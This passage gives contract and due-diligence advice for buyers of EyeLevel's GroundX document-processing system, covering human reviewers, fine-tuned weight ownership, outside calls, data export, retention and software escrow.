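On its pricing page, EyeLevel describes "premium ingest" as its best vision model plus "a human in the loop" to check pages. It doesn't say there who these people are or how they would work at an air-gapped site. EyeLevel staff would need access to the documents, while a customer using its own employees would have to budget for their time. A buyer should also ask whether any accuracy figure in a sales presentation includes the reviewers' corrections.

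EyeLevel also offers to fine-tune its vision model on a customer's documents. The resulting weights may retain traces of those documents, so the contract should state where the training happens, who owns the new weights, and whether EyeLevel may keep a copy or use them for anyone else. On the same page, EyeLevel promises that on-premises installations "make no outside calls". But an administrator can turn on outside services for summaries and OCR, so the contract should include that promise for the customer's exact configuration.

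EyeLevel says that customers own both their documents and GroundX's output, and other software can read the databases that hold them. But an exported copy of the database is usable only if someone outside EyeLevel knows what the fields mean. The customer should ask for the original files, the extracted and rewritten text, the labels and the page coordinates in a documented format. The vectors are of little use without the embedding model that made them. Before going live, the customer can export 100 documents, load them into a different search system and see what is missing.

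If customers try the cloud version first and then cancel, EyeLevel keeps their files for free in case they return, so they have to delete the files themselves or ask EyeLevel to. Some of the cloud tools also send parts of the documents to an outside language model. EyeLevel says its contract bars that model's provider from storing the data or training on it, and a buyer should ask for the provider's name and a copy of the clause.

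Finally, the customer needs the right to keep running GroundX if EyeLevel stops supporting it. This requires a perpetual licence for the last version installed, a key that works offline and doesn't expire, and permission to hire someone else for repairs. The usual safeguard is escrow, in which an independent company holds the source code and releases it if the vendor goes bankrupt or abandons the product. For GroundX, the deposit should also contain the model weights, the container images and the instructions for building them, with a new deposit after each update. An engineer from outside EyeLevel should build a working system from the deposit once, while EyeLevel's staff are still available to supply anything missing.
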